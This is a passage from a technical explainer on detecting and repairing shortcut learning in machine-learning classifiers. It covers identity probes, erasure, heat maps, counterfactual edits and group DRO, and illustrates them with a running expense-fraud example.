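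Large differences between people had apparently obscured a small difference between mental states. Erasing the differences between people is similar to measuring each person's change from their own baseline. This may limit the practical gain, because a new person with a single recording has no such baseline. Lin and colleagues describe the erasure as coming before the cross-validation, so it seems to have used the test people's recordings in both states.

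### What carries identity

The third test looks for the part of the signal that makes people recognisable. The power of an EEG signal falls as frequency rises, and brain rhythms appear as peaks above this smooth background, called the aperiodic component. The shape of this background differs between people but is fairly stable within each person. Lin and colleagues fitted the background of each recording, divided it out, and fed the result back into the models.

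For LaBraM and CBraMod, this lowered the identity probe's accuracy by 9 to 19 points on every dataset. Removing the peaks with the same procedure changed it by at most 0.8 points, so the processing itself did not cause the drop. But the background is only one of several features that carry identity. Without it, the probe still identified 69% of LaBraM's windows correctly on the arithmetic data, where chance is about 3%. The accuracy of REVE's probe hardly changed. *DEFT* (2026) similarly reports that how easily a probe finds identity depends on both the model and the dataset, and that even short stretches of signal contain it.

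The fourth test used probes at eight depths in each network and showed that people become easy to tell apart within the first two or three processing blocks. Accuracy for the Alzheimer's label peaked early, at 78% to 83%, and then declined slightly. Accuracy for stress started at 47% to 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and fell with depth in all three models. Lin and colleagues describe this fall as the loss of a modest signal, but the starting accuracy gives no evidence that there was one.

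The last test is whether a change of state moves everyone's embedding in the same direction. For each person, Lin and colleagues subtracted the average embedding in one state from the average in the other. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the differences for each pair of people, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged 0.07 to 0.15 for arithmetic, which indicates a weak but shared direction, and about zero for sleep deprivation.

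Sleep deprivation was associated with differences within each person (p ≤ 0.001), but these differences had no common direction across people. A classifier calibrated on one person could therefore work well for that person and fail for everyone else. The differences may not reflect tiredness, since the rested and sleep-deprived recordings came from separate sessions and the electrodes may have been positioned slightly differently.

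### When each person has only one label

Erasing identity from the embeddings can't show whether an Alzheimer's classifier relied on the disease or on irrelevant traits. If every person has the same average embedding after erasure, the average over all patients must equal the average over all healthy people. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier can then detect the disease, even if the original embeddings contained a reliable sign of it. Accuracy would drop in either case, so Lin and colleagues leave this result undefined.

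A milder version of the problem arises whenever the erased property is related to the label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Suppose an eraser has removed every average difference between people with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. Let m₁ be the remaining average embedding for people with a collapsed lung and m₀ the average for people without one. If a share π₁ of the people with tubes have a collapsed lung, and a share π₀ of those without tubes, the averages of the tube and no-tube groups still differ by

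(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Ordinary erasure makes this difference zero. Unless tubes and diagnosis are unrelated, m₁ must then equal m₀, and the linear signal for the diagnosis disappears. An eraser that preserves some of that signal must leave traces of the tube among people with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues found such traces after LEACE, although a test that ignored the diagnosis had suggested there were few.

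Their alternative erases only the differences within each diagnosis, and it restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE. On the Alzheimer's data, it would make the patients alike on average, and the healthy people alike on average, but keep the difference between the two groups. That difference includes any personal traits that distinguish the recruited patients from the recruited healthy people, so the ambiguity would remain.

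Lin and colleagues recommend recording each person in both states where the condition allows it. This isn't possible with a dementia diagnosis, so a developer needs independent evidence that the features reflect the disease. Adding patients from another source could make the source itself a cue, as in the merged X-ray collections. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, linear probes on five EEG models distinguished recordings in this Alzheimer's dataset from those in another collection with an AUC of 1.000, compared with about 0.5 when the source labels were shuffled.

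### Information present and information used

A successful identity probe shows that the embedding contains identity information, but the classifier's final layer may ignore it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) illustrated this limit in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They replaced the final layer of a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays and trained the new layer to predict the patient's race. The new layer achieved AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for the three racial groups.

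A network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, and even a network with random weights scored 0.67 to 0.75. So the probe can succeed even if the disease network learned nothing about race. An untrained copy of the same network is a useful baseline for any identity probe, and a stricter one than random numbers. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a property. They found no strong evidence that their disease models used race, though they could not exclude weak effects.

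*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language models can also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses such properties by erasing them from its embeddings and measuring how well its existing final layer still predicted words. They used an older linear erasure method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction the probe finds.

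| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (always guessing the commonest class) | Word prediction before erasure | After erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
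| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. The last column shows an essential control, which removes the same number of directions at random. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 at random did almost as much damage, so most of the drop in performance can't be attributed to losing grammatical information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important the property was to the model (0.085), though six is too few to show that they are unrelated.

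Elazar and colleagues left the final layer unchanged after the erasure, whereas Lin and colleagues trained a new label classifier on the erased embeddings. Retraining tests whether a classifier can work without identity. To test whether an existing classifier uses identity, a developer should keep that classifier fixed and compare the effect of erasing identity with the effect of removing random directions. Even then, erasure may remove other properties correlated with identity, and the result remains ambiguous if each person has one label.

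A probe can still provide a useful warning. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) examined three models that predict people's emotions while they watch videos. Each video has one emotion label, so a model that recognises the video can predict the label even for a new viewer. Linear probes identified the video at 6 to 15 times the chance rate. The models' accuracy was 2 to 44 points lower on new viewers watching new videos than on new viewers watching videos used in training.

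On the larger dataset, the models whose embeddings revealed most about the video also lost the most accuracy. In the version with nine emotions, the probe accuracies were 55%, 36% and 25%, and the corresponding losses were 44, 26 and 2 points. These losses are probably underestimates, because the models had seen all the videos in pretraining.

Different uses of personal information also need different tests. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), Askari and Golnari trained small classifiers on the embeddings of chest X-ray models and tried to detect which patients had been in the training data. How clearly an embedding revealed a patient's sex, race or age barely predicted how easy that patient was to detect. Erasing those traits with LEACE did not change detection but narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the classifier missed disease.

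Detection depended far more on the size of the classifier and how long it trained. With embeddings from one model, the AUC for detecting training patients was 0.694 with a linear classifier and 0.907 with a larger one, while their AUCs for diagnosis were similar (0.772 and 0.766). A simple final classifier can therefore reduce memorisation of patients with little loss of accuracy. A developer who probes only for demographic traits would miss that memorisation.

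### Known people and new people

An identity probe can name only people it has examples of. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), Tai distinguishes matching a recording to a known person from inferring properties of a new person. With reference recordings of 20 people, matching each new window to the person with the nearest average embedding identified the right person up to 95% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The rate was only 47% for another model and 20% on a sleep dataset with 13 people.

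There was no name to recover for people outside the reference set, but a decoder could still estimate properties of their brain signals, such as the power at different frequencies. Across eight settings, the correlation between its estimates and the true values was 0.28 to 0.45 higher than in control tests. Properties that new people share with the training group can also raise a subject-wise score, which recognizing individuals can't do. The inferred properties describe individual windows of signal, so Tai's results don't show whether they are stable personal traits.

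Adding noise to the embeddings made people harder to match, but the signal properties remained detectable. A shortcut based on shared traits may therefore remain even when individuals are unrecognisable.

Tests for recognition can also be negative. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, Subramanian (2026) trained models to forecast the forces under people's feet as they walked, using recordings from 165 people. For each segment of a recording, the test searched the other recordings for the most similar embedding and checked whether it came from the same person. Across the four neural networks, the match was correct 12% to 21% of the time, against a nominal chance rate of 0.9%. Yet a test that treated each person as one observation was not significant for any of the four networks (p = 1 after correction for multiple tests).

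Both results can be right if a few easily matched people account for most of the correct matches. A baseline that learns nothing and only repeats the last observed value also found the right person 14% of the time. People's walking patterns are evidently distinctive in the raw signal, so correct matches are poor evidence that the networks had memorised anyone.

But forecasts for a person did improve when a model had trained on another recording of that person. Subramanian tested this on the 54 people with more than one recording, comparing these models with ones that had not trained on that person. The error of one network, a GRU, fell from 0.218 to 0.156, or about 28%, and two other networks improved by smaller amounts. The baseline that learns nothing did slightly worse. A model can therefore benefit from having trained on a person even when a recognition test is negative. The cause of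 the gain is unclear, because a person's gait and the way a study recorded it can't be separated in these data.

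## Find the cue and show that the model uses it

A recognition test or an identity probe can show that a model tells people apart, but not which cue it uses. The cue might be the colour of a form, the hum of a microphone or a turn of phrase. To find it, a developer first collects candidates from the data or from explanations of the model's answers. Each candidate remains unconfirmed until the developer runs a counterfactual test, which means changing only that cue in real inputs and checking whether the model's answers change.

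### Candidates from the data alone

The cheapest way to get candidates is to rank every feature by its association with the label. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, do this for encrypted network traffic with a program called BiasSeeker, which needs no trained classifier. It scores each field of a data packet by its adjusted mutual information with the label:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_X, H_Y) − E)

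Here I is the mutual information between the field and the label, E is the expected value of I if the labels were shuffled, and H_X and H_Y are the entropies of the field and the label. A score of 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. In the expense archive, form colour would score about 0.65. An expert then searches the top of the list for fields with no plausible connection to the label, such as checksums or timestamps.

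Good evidence also ranks high on such a list, so telling it apart from shortcuts depends mostly on the expert's judgement. A cue needs some association with the label to become a shortcut, but it doesn't need a high score, which the paper describes as necessary but not sufficient. A mark on one picture in 50,000 has almost no mutual information with the label, yet Yang and colleagues found that a single marked picture can sometimes shift a network's probabilities.

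Text has no fixed list of fields to rank. For *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model batches of sentence pairs from MNLI, without their labels, and asked it for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. It proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The researchers kept those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then selected the ten best. This method can't find a writer's style or favourite subject, because neither fits in a line of code.

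The researchers also searched a collection of chatbot answers that people had compared. In one part, the preferred answers more often named a Harry Potter house (odds ratio 3.6). The researchers attributed this to the topics in the collection and did not test any model for it.

### How a heat map works

Explanations of a trained model are the other source of candidate cues. For images, the most common explanation is a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to one answer.

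Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the channel's pattern appears in the picture. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j), n the number of positions, and y the network's score for the class. Grad-CAM gives each channel the weight

α_k = (1/n) Σ_(i,j) ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

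and each position the heat

max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

A channel's weight is how much the score changes, on average, when the channel's values are raised slightly. Suppose one channel has a value of 4 over a horse and a weight of 0.1, while another has a value of 3 over some lettering in the corner and a weight of 0.8. The heat is then 0.4 on the horse and 2.4 on the lettering. Grad-CAM then stretches the grid to the size of the picture, which blurs the map. In a standard ResNet-50, each grid position covers about 32 × 32 pixels.

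Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards. If neuron i contributed z_ij to neuron j, and neuron j has relevance R_j, then neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and got three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

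### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers did very well on horses. The heat maps for one, a neural network, centred on the horse and rider. The heat maps for the other, an older design based on Fisher vectors, often centred on a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed tag giving the picture's source. The classifier had learned to treat this tag as a sign of a horse.

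Inspecting heat maps one by one is slow, so the researchers developed a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to sort them:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most like it, and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps fall into k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, so a large jump after the k-th suggests k groups.
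5. Look at a few maps from each group.

The horse pictures fell into four groups. The maps centred on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. SpRAy also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by plain blue borders, which were there only to make the pictures square. People had missed this cue when they inspected maps for all 20 classes.

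Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show how the tag changes the answer.

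Clustering finds only cues that recur. It would probably group the 60 blue forms together, but it would miss a name that appears on only one X-ray.

### Can a heat map show that a model recognises people?

*How You Split Matters* (Rumala, 2023) used Grad-CAM to look for identity confounding in repeated brain scans of 111 people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. The network's accuracy was 97.3% with a record-wise split and 67.1% with a subject-wise split. On scans of 26 other people, the networks trained under the two splits scored 38.7% and 42.2% respectively, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would score 33%.

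In the published examples of correctly identified Alzheimer's patients, the maps for the subject-wise network highlight areas inside the brain. In the maps for the record-wise network, the highlighted areas are more scattered and partly outside the brain. Rumala reads this as a possible sign that the record-wise network had learned to recognise individual people.

The drop in accuracy supports that reading better than the maps do. Brains differ from person to person, so a network that recognised people by their anatomy could produce a map entirely inside the brain. The subject-wise network's maps looked more plausible, but that network was not reliably better at diagnosing new people. The maps do suggest blanking out everything outside the brain to see whether the record-wise network still does so well on people in its training data.

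### Recurring concepts in sounds

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) presents a method for describing in words the sounds that most affect a classifier's output. The researchers divided each clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silenced different combinations of them, and recorded how the output changed. They trained a second model to predict the output based on which pieces were silent, and used it to estimate how important each piece was. They then kept the most important 10% and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what was left, and a text model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts for each class. A concept counted only if at least three audio-language models supported it.

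To test the method, they trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with a companion sound. They then compared recall (averaged over the target and all other sounds) on test clips with and without the companion.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concept found for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
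| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The first four classifiers had learned a shortcut, and the method clearly identified three of the four companions. For wind it gave only a vague description, which a person could clarify by listening to the clips. The dog classifier did equally well without the clock (p = 0.433), and no concept for it mentioned a clock. This is correct, but one pair without a shortcut isn't enough to estimate how often the method gives false positives.

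Some concepts were misleading. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method returned "explosion", which misdescribed the clapping, and "beep". Half of those 30 clips contained music, and Bolaños and colleagues think abruptly cut music may have sounded like a beep. They consider such findings a strength because these may reveal further shortcuts in the data, but they did not test whether the classifier used the music.

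### Explanations can miss a cue that nobody suspects

The horse tag was easy to recognise once a map highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They then compared models that relied on the cue with models that didn't. Adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class in the models that relied on it, and less than 10% in the models that didn't.

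They scored how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, and considered scores of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity. The table shows the range of scores across four methods of making heat maps.

| Tagged images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

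The maps marked the tag even when the model ignored it, and there was hardly any difference for the dogs. A heat map that highlights a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that object. None of the methods reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two hand X-ray models (0.35 to 0.39), so reliance on the tag had changed the maps. But a developer normally has no sound model for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

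Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a planted cue was 4. It was 3 among people who saw explanations but had no warning about possible cues. The median was 2 only among people who knew which cues to suspect and saw scores for how much the model used named concepts, including the planted cues. Among people who had the same warning but saw heat maps, it was 3.

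*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published later in 2022, is more optimistic. It proposes a measure for directly comparing all types of explanation, including for unknown cues, and argues that some of them may be effective. Results since then have been mixed. The audio method did well on clearly audible companions. But in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) applied SpRAy to a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces, and the eigenvalues suggested nine groups while the maps formed an almost continuous cloud. Many maps highlighted the area around the eyes, which could mean that the classifier was using the glasses or something next to them.

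### Cases where the cue and the label disagree

Before editing any input, a developer can look at how the model treats existing counterexamples. Suppose a cue b usually goes with label k. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate

r_present = P(the model predicts k | b is present and the true label is not k)

and compare it with r_absent, the rate at which the model predicts k when the cue is absent. (For a fair comparison, the examples without the cue should also have a true label other than k.) If the model relies on the cue, r_present will be higher.

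In an invented example, a model is tested on sentence pairs that are not contradictions. It wrongly calls 60 of the 400 pairs with a negation contradictions (15%), compared with 200 of the 4,000 pairs without one (5%). A two-proportion test gives z = 8.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But the pairs with negations might simply be harder, so the comparison serves only for screening. In *UNMASK*, all ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

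In the expense archive, r_present would be zero divided by zero, because no honest claim is on a blue form.

### Put the blue form on honest claims

The developer can make the missing cases by copying each claim onto a form of the other color. If she copies the 920 honest claims onto blue forms, with the same amounts, dates and receipts, the classifier flags all 920, though it flagged none of them on white forms. It no longer flags any of the 60 fraudulent blue claims once they are copied onto white forms.

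No split of the old data could have shown this, because the honest claims in every split are on white paper. The model's results on the edited claims predict the 490 false alarms that occur after all staff start using the blue form.

The spurious score and the M score, described earlier for planted marks, are also tests of this kind. They work because the tester can add a known mark to any image. Adding or removing a pattern in a sentence is harder, because the sentence still has to make sense and keep its label.

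### Rewriting sentences

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs so that a pattern disappeared but the relation between the sentences stayed the same. The pattern's own line of code checked that it had gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, then labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label, and GPT-4o tried again if the two disagreed. The rewriting cost about $7. For each accepted pair, the effect is

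Δp = P(k | edited pair) − P(k | original pair)

A pattern counted as used if its average effect was below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave p < 0.01. The table shows the average effect on BERT for five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label k | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both models |
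| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both models |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both models |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

RoBERTa does seem to be unaffected by three of the patterns. In all three training runs, removing them changed its probabilities by less than three points on average. The result in the last row is less certain. Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence that a model need not use a cue with a high odds ratio. But the average effect on BERT was nearly as large as that of ordinary negation, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Failing to detect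 an effect with so few examples doesn't show that the model ignores the cue, and cues from one person will often have few examples.

### Changing one feature of a face

For images, a generator can make the edits. Chen and colleagues used StyleGAN, which produces realistic pictures from thousands of adjustable numbers, many of which each control one recognisable feature, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Their program, DETECT, generates a face, finds the numbers that most affect a glasses classifier's score, and shifts them one at a time. If a shift lowers the score by more than 40%, a vision-language model compares the two pictures to check whether the glasses have changed. If they haven't, DETECT records the feature that did change as spurious. Unlike a test with a planted mark, this method can find features that nobody suspected.

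A ResNet-50 detected glasses with 99.7% accuracy, and SWAG, a transformer reputed to resist spurious features, did so with 99.2%. Of the numbers that strongly affected ResNet-50, 65% controlled the glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. ResNet-50 also reacted to eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, while SWAG reacted more to lighting and the width of the face.

Those percentages depend on what counts as irrelevant; the style of the frames, for example, is arguably part of the glasses. They are also not error rates, because a large drop in the score doesn't always change the answer. And the generator can only vary features it has learned to generate, which may not include a mark from one person's pictures.

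### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Some attributes can't be edited cleanly. Nobody can make a patient's X-ray ten years older and leave everything else alone. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change the model instead of the input. Their method, ShorT, works as follows:

1. Give the network a second output that predicts the attribute, such as age, alongside the diagnosis.
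2. Multiply the second output's gradient by a factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor makes these layers encode age more strongly, a negative one makes them discard it, and zero gives ordinary training.
3. Train many networks with different factors. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five networks for each.
4. Measure how well a new final layer can predict age from each network, and how much the network's rates of true and false positives vary with patients' age.
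5. Calculate the rank correlation between the two measurements.

If networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal errors, age is probably acting as a shortcut. A negative correlation in the table is evidence of this, because stronger encoding means a smaller error in predicting age.

| Condition and data | Age gap between classes | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
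| Same, with the age gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Same, with the age gap removed | About zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The widened and balanced versions show that the method responds to a shortcut of known strength. They also confirm that how well a network encodes age does not reliably show how much it uses age. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates differed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. In a separate test, networks that encoded race more strongly were also less fair at detecting enlarged hearts, and some networks were fairer than the original with no loss of accuracy.

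For acne, the model missed far more cases in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause this difference, but it would be safer to say that they did not detect one. The correlation for acne is close to the one for fluid on the original data, and the two conclusions differ mainly because the p-values fall on opposite sides of 5%.

### How these tests mislead

An edit can change more than the cue. A person who checked 100 of the rewritten texts in *UNMASK* found that six no longer clearly had the same label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". In StyleGAN, adding glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows. Copying a claim onto a blue form also means scanning it again, and the classifier might react to the new scan. The developer can check for this with a control edit, which goes through the same process without adding the cue. They can copy the honest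 claims onto fresh white forms, which should not change the classifier's output, and onto green ones. If the classifier flags the green forms too, it has learned to flag any unusual colour.

A cue may also carry real information. *UNMASK* also examined a classifier of toxic comments, where insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava list this pattern as spurious, but insults are much of what makes a comment toxic. On film reviews, by contrast, they found no reliance on patterns such as "excellent", presumably because the rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words. The test measures whether a model uses a cue, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether that use is legitimate. For instance, if the blue form had no space for receipts,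 claims on it might deserve extra scrutiny whoever filed them.

One cue can also substitute for another. Suppose the old blue form also has the company's former address on it. The table shows how many claims each of three possible classifiers would flag after various edits.

| Rule | Frauds flagged of 60: colour removed | Address removed | Both removed | Honest claims flagged of 920: colour added | Both added |
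|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if blue | 0 | 60 | 0 | 920 | 920 |
| Flag if blue or old address | 60 | 60 | 0 | 920 | 920 |
| Flag if blue and old address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 920 |

With the second rule, removing either cue alone has no effect, so a developer might conclude that the model uses neither. With the third, adding the colour alone has no effect. Removing and adding the cues, both separately and together, distinguishes all three rules. *UNMASK* usually removed several patterns at once, so its figures are upper limits on the effect of each pattern alone. In the toxic comments, for example, BERT appeared to use interjections when other patterns disappeared with them, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect (p = 0.068).

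### Comparing the detection methods

Each method misses different things, so developers usually need several. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical image embeddings, includes tests from several lines of research. The table covers the methods in this section and the earlier steps.

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and identity-only baseline | Who supplied or labelled each record | Whether a few people dominate a class, and how well names alone predict labels | Rare marks, and whether a model uses any of this |
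| Record-wise and subject-wise splits compared | Person identifiers | How far the score depends on testing with known people | Which cue is responsible, and false alarms on cases absent from the data |
| Held-out site | Data from several sites | Whether the score holds at a new source | Cues common to all sites |
| Permutation test | Person identifiers and many retrainings | Whether recognising people could explain the score | Which cue is responsible, and a real signal if shuffled scores are near the maximum |
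| Identity probe | The model's embeddings | Whether they contain identity | Whether the classifier uses it |
| Erasing identity, with a random control | Embeddings, and people with records under both labels | Whether a fixed classifier depends on identity | Nonlinear traces of identity |
| Ranking by association | Features and labels | Candidate cues | Rare cues, and the difference between core and spurious |
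| Heat map | The model and an input that contains the cue | Where in the input an answer seems to come from | Diffuse cues such as blur, and how much the answer would change |
| Clustered maps or recurring concepts | Many explanations and a person to review them | Candidate cues that recur in a class | Rare cues, and cues that overlap the object itself |
| Screening statistic | Examples where cue and label disagree | Whether the model predicts the cue's label too often | Cues without counterexamples, and other causes of the difference |
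| Counterfactual edit | A suspected cue and a clean way to change it | Whether the cue changes answers, and by how much | Unsuspected cues, and whether the use is legitimate |
| Generated variants (DETECT) | A generator for the same kind of image | Features that affect the score, including unsuspected ones | Features the generator can't vary or separate |
| ShorT | Labels for the attribute and about 100 trained models | Whether unequal errors grow with the encoding of the attribute | Attributes nobody recorded, and weak effects |

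## Retrain the classifier and check that the rule has gone

The right repair depends on what the developer knows. A developer who has confirmed a cue with a counterfactual test can change the data. One who has labelled the groups of cases, such as honest claims on blue forms, can change what training minimises. A developer who has done neither has to guess from the model's errors which cases matter, and the evidence for this approach is much weaker.

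### If the developer knows the cue

The most direct repair is to collect cases in which the cue and the label do not occur together. Suppose the expense office finds 30 honest claims that other staff filed on blue forms. The precision of the rule "blue form means fraud" then falls from 100% to 67% (60 of 90 claims), and for the claims from those other staff it is zero.

The 30 claims expose the error but don't correct it. A classifier that sees only the colour would still give a blue form a 67% chance of fraud, and flag it. The office would need more than 60 honest blue claims to bring that chance below half, and 2,760 to bring it down to the 2.1% found on white forms. It can do better by also reducing the weight of the one employee. If the 60 fraudulent claims count as only ten, the median for the staff, the chance of fraud on a blue form falls to 10/40, or 25%. (The limit on tweets per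 user in the rebalanced hate-speech data had the same purpose.)

Making the missing cases is often quicker than collecting them. If the office copies every claim onto a form of the other colour and trains on both versions, each colour has 80 fraudulent claims and 920 honest ones, so colour no longer predicts fraud. Copying only some of the claims would weaken the link but not remove it.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested repairs of this kind on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. The measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of cases the model handles worst. Exact edits, which put the same bird or car in front of a different background, raised it from 74.1% to 94.0% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 94.1% on UrbanCars. Edits by an image generator raised it to only 80.0% and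 72.0%. An automatic checker had approved these edits, but only 14% to 43% of them had changed the type of background.

Edits that make the label wrong do more damage. In a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, Alavi edited only the background, except in 5% of the edits, which swapped the bird for one of the other class but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. An office that copies claims should therefore check a sample of the copies by hand.

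Removing the cue, for instance by scanning all forms in grey, is even simpler, but the classifier may then start using the old address printed on the same forms. Weight decay, input noise and differential privacy can reduce the effect of a rare mark that nobody has identified, within the limits described earlier.

### If the groups have labels

With the 30 new claims, the archive has four groups: 60 fraudulent claims on blue forms, 30 honest ones on blue, 20 fraudulent ones on white and 920 honest ones on white. Plain training minimises the average loss over all 1,030 claims, so the largest group dominates. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

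min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_(i in g) ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, n_g is the size of group g, and ℓ is the loss on one example. Suppose colour is the only feature. If the model gives blue forms more than a 50% chance of fraud, the loss on the honest blue claims exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. If it gives them less, the loss on the fraudulent ones does. The same holds for white forms, so the best answer is 50% for both colours, and colour gets no weight. The model can improve on this only with features that separate fraud from honesty within each colour, such as receipts. Without the 30 new claims, the group of honest blue claims would be empty, and nothing in the objective would count against the blue rule. (Treating the groups equally also makes fraud look more common than it is, so the office would have to reset the score at which it flags a claim.)

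Group DRO fails when the network memorises its training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to reduce. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) reports this failure on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. When the networks were trained to convergence, plain training and group DRO both gave 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

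Stopping early raised group DRO to 88.3% on CelebA, 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MNLI. Plain training with the same early stopping scored 25.0%, 6.7% and 66.0%, but it had done better on the first two datasets when it ran to convergence. Even against the better of plain training's two results on each dataset, group DRO's gains were large, at 47, 26 and 12 points.

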